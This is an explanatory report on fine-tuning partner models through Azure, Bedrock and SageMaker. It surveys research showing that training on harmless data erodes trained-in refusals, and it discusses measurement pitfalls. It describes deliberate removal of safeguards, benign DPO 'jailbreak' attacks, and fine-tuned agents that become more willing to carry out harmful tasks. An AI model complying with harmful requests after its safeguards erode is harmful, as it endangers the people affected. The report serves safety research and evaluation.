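# Customer fine-tuning of partner models on cloud platforms and the loss of safeguards

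## How customers fine-tune another company's model on a cloud platform

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of examples. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. The model's developer sets the weights in a long and expensive training run. Fine-tuning adjusts them slightly so that the model can, for example, write in a firm's house style or sort its support tickets without pages of instructions each time.

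Cloud companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft Foundry, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, let a business fine-tune a third company's model, such as Meta's Llama on Bedrock or OpenAI's GPT on Azure. The business uploads a file of examples and gets back its own version of the model. A model that one company makes and another hosts in this way is a partner model.

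Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or malware. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when every example in the customer's file is harmless, because it changes the weights they depend on. A business that fine-tunes a claims assistant to be more polite can also make it more likely to help a criminal, and may never test for this. It isn't obvious whether the developer, the cloud provider or the customer should have caught the fault.

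### Developer, platform, customer and end user

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft its claims letters and picks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Azure. OpenAI is the developer, which made the model and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft is the platform, which hosts the weights, runs the training and serves the answers. The insurer is the customer, which chooses the training examples, pays for the fine-tuning job and decides what the result is for. The policyholder who types a question into the insurer's website is the end user, and will rarely know that a modified model is answering. The base model is GPT-4.1 as it was before the insurer's job, including OpenAI's safety training. The derivative is the modified model the job produces.

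One company can be both developer and platform. OpenAI has run its own fine-tuning service, and AWS offers its own Nova models on Bedrock alongside those of its partners. With a partner model, the developer and the platform are separate companies, and each party has different information. OpenAI knows how it trained GPT-4.1 to refuse, but the insurer writes the fine-tuning examples and cannot see the safety training. Microsoft holds both the weights and the insurer's training file, which helps explain why platforms do most of the checking of data and models, whatever the contracts say about responsibility.

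Customers need a platform to fine-tune some models but not others. Meta publishes the weights of Llama, an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware can download and train it themselves. GPT-4.1 is closed-weight, meaning that only OpenAI and its hosts hold the weights, so customers can train it only through a service that OpenAI or a host runs.

### The training file and the settings

A fine-tuning job begins with a file of example conversations. Azure takes the file in JSON Lines (JSONL) format, a text format in which each line is a complete record, here one conversation. Each conversation contains labelled messages: a system message with standing instructions, a message from the user, and the reply the customer wants the model to give. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* is for training a model to be sarcastic. Its system message describes a chatbot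 that is factual and sarcastic, the user asks how far away the Sun is, and the reply gives the right figure and adds "Just a quick drive, really." The file has ten such conversations, all about general knowledge.

Azure also requires at least ten examples, though Microsoft warns that so few will hardly influence the model. It advises customers to start with 50 carefully written examples and work up to hundreds or thousands. The file must be under 512 megabytes. In longer conversations, the customer can give a reply a weight of 0 so that it serves as context but the model isn't trained on it. Azure checks the uploaded file's format, encoding and size separately from any screening for harmful content.

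The customer then picks a base model, a training method and a price tier. On the Standard tier, the data stay in one region. On the cheaper Global tier, Microsoft copies the data and weights to wherever it has spare capacity. Most customers can leave the few remaining numerical settings at their defaults. The number of epochs is how many times training goes through the whole file. The batch size is the number of examples processed before each update to the weights. The default is 0.2% of the file, so a file of 1,000 examples gives batches of two and 500 updates per epoch. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and Microsoft suggests 0.02 to 0.2 times the rate used in the original training.

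Bedrock works in much the same way. The customer grants the service access to a folder in Amazon's S3 storage and submits the job from a web console or from code. According to AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*, a job can take several hours, depending on the size of the training file, the number of epochs and the batch size.

### SFT, DPO and RFT

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the customer's example answers, and Microsoft recommends it for most purposes. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. For a prompt x and an example answer with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, SFT lowers the quantity

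L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the loss, which is small when the model finds each token of the customer's answer likely. If the model gave the word "drive" a probability of 0.01 at first and training raises this to 0.5, that word's share of the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to each prompt, one that the customer prefers and one that it rejects. This suits a case where both letters to a policyholder are correct and one has the better tone. Write s(y) for the logarithm of p(y | x) / p₀(y | x), where p₀ is the probability that the model gave the answer before training. The score s(y) is positive if training has made the answer likelier and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss for one pair is then

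L = −log σ(β · [s(preferred) − s(rejected)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how hard the training pushes. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens.

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) does not require example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is either code that scores answers or another AI model that judges them. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and Bedrock updates the model using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer's score with the others in its group. For example, if four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO subtracts the average (0.5) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.5), giving 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update then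 makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

If all four answers score 0, each equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This is presumably why AWS tells customers whose rewards stay at 0% to start with SFT, and says RFT may be unnecessary where rewards already exceed 95%. AWS suggests 100 to 200 examples for a first attempt.

None of these objectives contains a term for refusals. DPO compares the model with its earlier version, but only on the customer's preference pairs. Unless the training file includes harmful requests with refusals as the right answer, or the grader rewards refusing them, nothing in the training corrects the model once it begins to refuse such requests less often.

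### LoRA

A large model has billions of weights. Changing all of them for every customer would be slow, and it would leave the platform with a full-sized copy to store after each job. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The model then computes with

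W′ = W + BA.

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two are added entry by entry. The number r, called the rank, is small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Training usually starts with B at zero, so W′ equals W and the derivative model initially gives the same answers as the base model. Training then changes only B and A.

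The method makes a low-rank change to the original matrix, W, which keeps its full rank. Microsoft's description of the method as approximating the original matrix with one of lower rank is a little loose.

Because W is frozen, the developer's safety training remains intact in it, and deleting B and A restores the base model. But the customer's users get every answer from W + BA, and a small BA can turn a refusal into compliance if it pushes in that direction.

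### The customer's private copy

At the end of each epoch, Azure saves a checkpoint, a working version of the model at that stage of training. When the job finishes, the customer can choose among the three latest. An earlier one is sometimes better, because a model that sees the same examples too often starts to memorise them. When the customer deploys a checkpoint, Azure loads it onto running machines and gives it a name that the insurer's software can use to send it requests. Ordinary Foundry users at the customer's firm may train a model, but deploying it requires an owner's role or a similar permission. Azure charges for hosting by the hour, even if nobody uses the model. After 15 days without a request, Azure deletes the deployment but keeps the derivative, which the customer can deploy again.

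Customers can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. Azure allows this for OpenAI's models. Bedrock has allowed it since 16 October 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A model in use may therefore have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning since the developer tested the original for safety.

*Customize models in Amazon Bedrock with your own data*, AWS's announcement of the feature, promised customers that they could adapt models "privately and securely". Private here means that a customer's derivative answers only that customer's requests, while everyone else continues to use the unchanged base model. If the model is closed-weight, the customer pays to use the derivative and gets a name to call it by, but the weights stay on the platform's machines. Azure customers can copy a checkpoint from one of their accounts to another,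 but only within Azure. The platform therefore keeps considerable power over the derivative, including the ability to switch it off when the base model is retired.

### Safeguards in the weights and filters around the model

When GPT-4.1 declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal is the text that its weights make most likely after such a request, not the output of a separate component. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can change how the model responds. It can also change whether the model obeys a system message telling it to stay within the law, since the model follows such messages only as far as it has been trained to.

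A run-time filter is a classifier separate from the model, with its own weights. It checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it scores as harmful. The customer's fine-tuning job does not change the filter's weights. Bedrock's filter, Guardrails, covers harmful content, topics the customer has ruled out, and prompts meant to trick the model. Since March 2025, according to AWS, administrators have been able to require that requests pass through a particular guardrail.

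Fine-tuning can let more harmful answers past a platform's filter even if the filter doesn't change. In a hypothetical case, a base model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of the harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of harmful requests succeed. If fine-tuning then raises the model's compliance to 50% and the filter's miss rate stays the same, 5% succeed, 25 times as many. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a cleverly worded request may get past both. The filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a customer who can download the weights can avoid it by running the model elsewhere.

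### What customers can still fine-tune in December 2026

The choice of partner models shrank during 2026, especially among closed-weight models. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning on its own platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, as happened on 23 October 2026 to fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, a small reasoning model.

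Azure still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models. The table shows the models that Microsoft listed for fine-tuning in May 2026 and the dates when OpenAI retires them from its own service.

| Model on Azure | Method | Status on Azure | Shutdown at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | SFT | general release | none listed |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | SFT, DPO | general release | none listed |
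| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | SFT, DPO | general release | none listed |
| GPT-4.1 nano | SFT, DPO | general release | 23 October 2026 |
| o4-mini | RFT | general release | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | RFT | private preview, for selected customers | 11 December 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b | SFT | public preview | does not apply |

The models in the bottom row are open-weight. gpt-oss-20b comes from OpenAI, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Ministral from the French company Mistral. The dates in the last column apply only to OpenAI's own service. Platforms set their own dates for the copies they host, so a shutdown at OpenAI does not by itself end fine-tuning on Azure. It does, however, make a list from May an unreliable guide to December for GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and GPT-5.

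After 6 January, customers who want to fine-tune a closed GPT model will go to Azure, if Microsoft keeps the rest of its fine-tuning list. The model will be an old one, since the newest GPT on that list dates from August 2025. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber arrived on Bedrock in the first week of December, for customers to use to find security flaws.

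AWS's documents conflict on which partner models customers can fine-tune on Bedrock. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed eight, all in a single region, Oregon. Seven were versions of Llama, and the eighth, Claude 3 Haiku, was the only Anthropic model that Bedrock customers could fine-tune. But a rule in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* overrides the list. When a model nears retirement, AWS moves it into a state called Legacy, and from that day customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on it.

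| Partner model on the July list | Legacy since | End of service in Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B, 11B and 90B) | 7 January 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Llama 3.3 70B | 30 September 2026 | 30 March 2027 |

The July list was out of date, or at least incomplete, when AWS published it. Four of the eight models had already been removed from Bedrock, and Claude 3 Haiku had been Legacy for more than four months. Most likely, the list shows which models Bedrock's fine-tuning feature can technically handle, while whether Bedrock accepts a new job depends on the model's lifecycle state. Only the two Llama 3.1 models and Llama 3.3 70B were open to new jobs in July, and they have been closed since 30 September. Llama 3.3 70B, which AWS had opened to fine-tuning on 15 September 2025, was open for just over a year.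 The rule covers models added to Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and AWS has a separate lifecycle policy for later ones.

A customer who fine-tuned Llama before the deadline can keep its existing deployments and create a new pay-per-use deployment of the fine-tuned model. It cannot reserve new dedicated capacity, and AWS may cut off its access if it leaves the model idle for 15 days. Once the base model's service ends in March 2027, requests will fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer.

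RFT is the method Bedrock still offers for partner models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced the extension to OpenAI's gpt-oss and to Qwen on 17 February. The supported models are gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, again in Oregon, and neither was on the Legacy list in early November. AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* describes how the customer uploads a file of prompts, starts a job with a reward function and follows its progress, using the same software tools that OpenAI's customers already use. AWS advises starting with SFT if a model earns no reward, but its July list did not include SFT for either model on Bedrock.

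Customers can get around this gap by using SageMaker AI, AWS's general machine-learning service, which gained more open-weight models over the same months. On 25 March, AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning for gpt-oss-120b, several Qwen and DeepSeek models, and Llama 3.2 3B, which disappeared from Bedrock in July (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). On 30 June, AWS added two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, which customers can fine-tune with SFT, DPO or RFT (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models*, 2026).

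SageMaker requires only a little more skill than Bedrock. A customer can pick a model such as Llama 3.1 8B from a menu and choose a training method in a few clicks. With the "serverless" option, AWS finds and runs the machines. Teams that want more control can choose the machines for a single job or keep a permanent cluster, which AWS calls HyperPod. AWS's *Model customization* also describes an interface that lets customers write their own training loop, and so decide what the model learns from at every step, while AWS manages the hardware.

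At AWS's yearly re:Invent conference in the first week of December 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and agents, and invited customers to adapt it with their own data. Ergo gives businesses another model to fine-tune, but Amazon both developed it and runs the platform.

A customer can also train an open-weight model elsewhere and import the finished weights into Bedrock. AWS extended this import feature to Qwen3 in September 2025 and to gpt-oss that November. Under AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, the customer is responsible for complying with the model's licence. The training data need not pass through Bedrock, so AWS would have no data to check there and can judge the fine-tuned model only by how it behaves.

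## How much safety is lost when the training data is harmless

Since 2023 researchers have tested models fine-tuned on entirely harmless data, such as general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and medical exams, by sending them harmful requests and counting how many they fulfil. Most of the models fulfilled more harmful requests after the training than before. The increases range from less than one percentage point to 67, and some models became safer. Much of this variation comes from the choice of starting model and the counting method, so a single figure for the loss of safety would not mean much.

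### Safeguard erosion

Safeguard erosion is a weakening of a model's trained-in safety behaviour after fine-tuning, whether or not anyone intended it. In practice, researchers mostly look at refusals. If the insurer's model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and refuses 70 afterwards, its safeguards have eroded, even if it writes good claims letters.

A fine-tuned model that writes good letters may still have weaker safeguards, because refusals and general skill can change separately. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested models trained on records of AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. Some of the records were entirely harmless. All the trained models did worse on four benchmarks covering hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not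 fall, so a customer who tested only general skill would have missed the decline.

Safeguards can also erode without the model learning anything dangerous. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models of different sizes a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, got about 55% right, and the largest, with 405 billion, got about 85%. These scores stayed roughly the same after the researchers removed the models' safeguards. The knowledge was already in the weights, and safety training had only made the models refuse to share it.

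Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's danger by multiplying its score on the knowledge test by the share of harmful requests it fulfils. The same fall in refusals is therefore worse in a model that knows more. If the smallest and largest Llama models each fulfilled half of such requests, the estimates would be 0.28 for the smallest and 0.43 for the largest.

Some people remove safeguards on purpose by training a model on harmful requests with compliant answers. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish this from accidental loss, in which a well-meaning customer trains a model for an ordinary task and then offers it to others. Most of their original models fulfilled fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while some of the deliberately altered versions fulfilled up to 95%. Accidental loss is harder to notice because the customer has no reason to suspect it and the training file contains nothing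 harmful.

### Measuring the loss

Researchers measure erosion by giving a model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. A judge decides whether the model complied with each request, and the share it complied with is the harmful compliance rate. Papers often call this rate the harmfulness score or the attack success rate, even when there is no attacker. Erosion is the rate after fine-tuning minus the rate before.

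The rate depends heavily on which requests are used. SORRY-Bench, a widely used set, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Some ask for a death threat or for help with terrorism. Others ask for medical, legal or financial advice that a chatbot may not be qualified to give, and many developers would want their model to answer at least some of those. A model that fulfils 30% of SORRY-Bench may still refuse every request about weapons. Other sets have a different mix, and some contain requests worded to get round a refusal, so the rate on one set is weak evidence of the rate on another.

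Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so the judge is usually another AI model. SORRY-Bench uses a version of Mistral 7B trained on 2,640 answers that people had labelled as fulfilment or refusal. Its agreement with human labels was 81% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance. That is good, but the judge could still disagree with people on dozens of answers in a set of 440.

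A simpler judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the answer as compliance if it finds none. This method can greatly overstate compliance. The first version of *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reported that a small Llama model's refusals had collapsed after training on legal texts, with a harmful compliance rate of 70%. The program had missed refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the program searched only for straight ones. Correcting this error lowered the rate to 10%.

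A model can also achieve a low rate of harmful responses by refusing too many requests. One that refused everything would score perfectly but be useless, so careful studies test harmless requests as well.

### The first demonstration, and a test of its reliability

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models gave more harmful answers on average than before. The result mattered for cloud customers because GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed-weight and had been fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service.

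In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable such measurements are. The team, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the same two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to match Dolly's 14,624 examples. They trained with LoRA for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each.

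They also ran every job five times, each with a different random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it determines details such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Two models, two datasets, five seeds and five epochs give 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment, described below, brought the total to 150. The researchers tested each checkpoint on all 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

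Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. After the first epoch, it either kept rising or stayed at the higher level. Earlier results differed on this point. Qi and colleagues saw a small fall between one epoch and five, while another team saw a general rise.

The random seed made a surprisingly large difference. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, which is about 321 and 361 of the 440 requests. A platform that rejected any model that fulfilled more than 340 would pass the first model and fail the second, although the customer had used the same file and settings for both. A customer whose model failed could run the job again, and the new model might pass.

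The seed may not account for the whole gap of 40 requests, because Fraser and colleagues measured these scores at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, but at 0.7 it can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. When the researchers tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its scores varied more than the base model's. Llama's average score was also higher at higher temperatures, while temperature made no visible difference to Mistral's. A single test is therefore a weak basis for a decision, especially for a fine-tuned model.

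Compliant answers also vary in how harmful they are. For the hate-speech requests, the researchers ran each answer that the judge had counted as compliant through Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Mistral's answers became more toxic on average after training on Dolly, and some were extremely toxic. Llama complied with more of the requests as training went on, but its answers were hardly more toxic than before, and some that the judge had counted as compliant were harmless remarks.

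### A model trained on its own answers

The other 50 checkpoints came from an experiment on what causes the loss. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had Llama 3.2 1B write the answers, and then trained the same model on them. The procedure and the number of weight updates were the same as before, but almost all the answers were ones the model would have written anyway.

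The model lost far less safety. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer after one epoch and only slightly less safe at the end than at the start. Most of the damage therefore comes from how far the training answers differ from the model's own, in content or style, rather than from fine-tuning itself. The experiment doesn't show why a new style of answering general questions should affect refusals.

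The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had already trained them to follow instructions, but its footnotes link to the plain pretrained versions, which Meta and Mistral also release. A plain pretrained model continues a text and often fails to answer questions. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise in harmful compliance may come from the model learning to answer questions in general, including harmful ones, rather than unlearning refusal. That would also fit the result of training on the model's own answers, which could not have taught it to answer any better.

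Paramkusham's corrected figures somewhat support this reading. That study trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B at ten times the learning rate and found harmful compliance of 10% to 13%, compared with 73% to 82% in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case. The comparison is rough because the requests and the judges also differed. The lessons about seeds and repeated tests hold either way, but the size of the rise is poor evidence of what a customer of an instruction-tuned model should expect.

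A small amount of harmless data can undo most of a model's safety training when that training is limited. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied its own safety training to a Llama 3.1 model, using DPO, until the model fulfilled none of the harmful requests in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, the model fulfilled 67% of them, and with 5,000 examples it fulfilled 68%, so almost all of the loss came with the first hundred. This is the largest loss from harmless data in the work discussed here. It is also the least typical, because the safety training consisted of two passes through a single dataset, and Meta's own is much more extensive. Still, the result shows that a customer can't assume a fine-tuning file is safe because it is small.

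### Medicine, law and finance

Alpaca and Dolly are collections of miscellaneous instructions, and few businesses would train on them. Three studies from 2026 come closer to what customers do.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Afterwards, the model fulfilled 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on which of three test sets they used. A separate table in the paper gives the rate before training as 7%. Training instead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or OpenOrca, a general instruction set, produced nearly the same results, so the subject of the training data seems to have mattered very little in this set-up.

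The paper reports no repeated runs for these figures. It presents a repair method and compares it with ordinary LoRA training, so the researchers had no particular reason to look for settings that make ordinary training safer. Their tests also include requests worded to get around refusals, and a model may fail on those while still refusing a plain request.

Paramkusham's study used plain requests and found much smaller losses. It covers three small models, each trained on health, legal and financial data, with three seeds for every combination. The 200 test requests come from HarmBench, another public set. One of the models, TinyLlama, fulfilled all 200 before any fine-tuning, so it had no safeguards to lose. In the other two, the share of requests fulfilled rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. This average includes runs on data with deliberately misleading statements mixed in. The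 table shows the results for the unaltered data next to those from the other two studies.

| Study | Base model | Harmless training data | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama 3.1, safety-trained by the researchers | 100 general instructions | 0% | 67% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B | medical exam questions | 7% | 33–38% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B | school mathematics | 7% | 34–39% |
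| Paramkusham | Gemma 2 2B | health | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma 2 2B | law | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma 2 2B | finance | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | health | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | law | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | finance | 8.5% | 11.2% |

A rise of a few points can be large relative to the starting rate. After training on health data, Gemma fulfilled about 24 of 200 harmful requests, up from 3. It still refused most of them, but a person trying harmful requests at random would succeed about eight times as often. Paramkusham's program counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if the answer would be useless to a criminal, so the true rates of harmful help may be lower.

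The same study shows why customers can't infer safety from accuracy. After training on law or finance, the small Llama did slightly better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but fulfilled slightly more harmful requests. After training on health or finance, Gemma did worse on TruthfulQA and also fulfilled more harmful requests.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) paired 14 medical models that other groups had built and released with the corresponding general-purpose models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. They used a judge model to classify whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

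Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rates were 3.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion weights but safer at 27 billion.

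UltraMedical is evidence that a model can be specialised without becoming less safe. It isn't a guide to getting the same result, because each group used its own data and training method, and the study does not separate their effects. The lack of change on average also needs careful interpretation, because the Llama models started with violation rates above 60%, which left them limited room to get worse. A model that refuses to write a phishing email may still follow a harmful order when controlling a robot, since its developer probably trained it on many more examples like the phishing request.

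### Which models and methods lose most

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, ran the broadest comparison of models. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two popular collections of harmless conversations, and tested 235 variants in eleven categories of harm. Llama 3 stayed comparatively stable, Qwen 2.5 became slightly safer, and Gemma lost the most safety. Mistral's results varied the most, possibly because the company had released its model without specific safety training.

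Gemma also did worse than Llama in the two studies that trained it on specialist data. In Paramkusham's tests, its rate rose more than the small Llama's after training on health data. Asif and Amiri trained models on school mathematics and measured rates of 39% to 46% for Gemma 2 2B, against 34% to 39% for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. These models are all old now, and the pattern may not carry over to Gemma 4, the version that SageMaker customers can fine-tune.

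The training method also mattered. Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA and IA³, a similar method that trains a few scaling factors inside the model, with two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and train a string of artificial tokens to put before every prompt. LoRA and IA³ generally reduced safety less. This is moderately good news for cloud customers, because Microsoft uses LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues also trained 96 models on programming tasks and found no significant difference in safety between these and the conversational models, which agrees with Asif and Amiri's finding that the subject of the training data matters little.

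An average over many kinds of request can hide a serious loss of safety in one of them. In Taraghi and colleagues' tests, refusals of requests involving child abuse and adult content were especially sensitive to fine-tuning. A customer whose product might receive such requests would need to check those categories separately.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the loss of safety also depends on which harmless examples the dataset contains. Some ordinary examples affect the model much as harmful ones do, although a human reader would see nothing wrong with them.

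### DPO, reinforcement training and agents

Almost all of these results come from SFT, but *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO on harmless preference pairs can also weaken refusals in both closed-weight and open-weight models.

The evidence on reinforcement fine-tuning is more encouraging. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether answers are right, as in mathematics or coding. They tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on five sets of harmful requests and report that this training maintained or improved the models' safety while improving their reasoning.

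They also offer a mathematical argument for why. The training rewards right answers and charges a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p₀(r) be the original probability of an answer of type r to some prompt, g(r) the chance that such an answer earns the reward, and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under these rules then gives the answer the probability

p(r) = p₀(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

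where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the probability of each type of answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If safe and unsafe answers earn the same reward on average, the factor favours neither and the share of safe answers stays put. More generally, writing s for how safe an answer is and w for exp(g/β), the share of safe answers can change by at most

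|Cov(s, w)| / E(w),

the covariance of safety and the reward factor divided by the average factor. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when they are unrelated.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. A mathematics grader gives both a refusal and a harmful answer 0, so their probabilities don't change. Now suppose the grader is an AI model that rewards helpfulness and gives the harmful answer 1 and the refusal 0. With β at 0.5, the factor for the harmful answer is e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 10% to 0.74/(0.9 + 0.74), or 45%. Refusals fall from 90% to 55%, even though no one wrote any harmful example answers.

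Bedrock allows both kinds of grader, so either case can apply to its customers. The argument also has a gap, even for the mathematics grader. It assumes an ideal model that can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on mathematics can therefore change the model's answers to harmful requests that never appear in the training file, and a penalty computed only on mathematics prompts would not reflect that change. Harmless data erodes safeguards through this kind of spillover, so the theory cannot rule out the erosion, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

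These results are encouraging but limited. Three of the six models with reinforcement training started from versions of Qwen without instruction training, which presumably had fewer refusals to lose. For comparison, the researchers used two models that other groups had trained with SFT on different data. Several of the researchers work for AWS, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning. Still, the contrast with other work is suggestive. Cho and colleagues saw no loss in the models they trained on GSM8K, while Asif and Amiri saw harmful compliance reach 34% or more after SFT on the same problems. But the two studies used different models as well as different methods, and Qwen held up well under LoRA in Taraghi and colleagues' tests. None of these studies compares SFT, DPO and RFT on the same model and task, which is the comparison a customer choosing among them would want.

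Losing refusals matters more in a model that will work as an agent, because it may carry out a harmful task rather than just describe it. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on harmless-looking agent data made models more willing to carry out harmful tasks, and that this happened across different models and fields of work. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* reports more mixed results. All the trained models did worse on the four general benchmarks, but only some behaved badly as agents, depending on how the researchers had produced the data. A customer who trains an agent therefore needs a test in which the model can act, since a set of questions may miss the problem or find a different one.

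### Whether careful settings avoid the loss

If overly aggressive training settings caused most of the damage, customers could avoid it without any special technique. The evidence is strongest for the learning rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose as the learning rate went above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then levelled off, and it suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy. However, the study used training examples selected for being unusual, so the result may not apply to an ordinary training file.

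Other studies do not fit that threshold well. Fraser and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, well below it, and harmful compliance still rose in every case. Paramkusham trained at 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times the threshold, and found only modest increases. Learning rates do not carry over exactly from one model or training method to another, and the doubt about Fraser and colleagues' starting models applies here too. Still, a low rate clearly does not guarantee safety. The threshold is also hard to use on Azure, because Microsoft gives its advice as a multiple of the rate used in the original training, and the customer may not know that rate.

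A lower learning rate also makes the model learn the customer's task more slowly. An experiment that measured both safety and task performance, on ordinary business data and with several seeds, would show how much safety a customer can keep for a given loss of performance. The evidence so far supports trying a lower rate and testing the result, but it does not show that careful settings prevent most of the safety loss.

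### From small open models to large hosted ones

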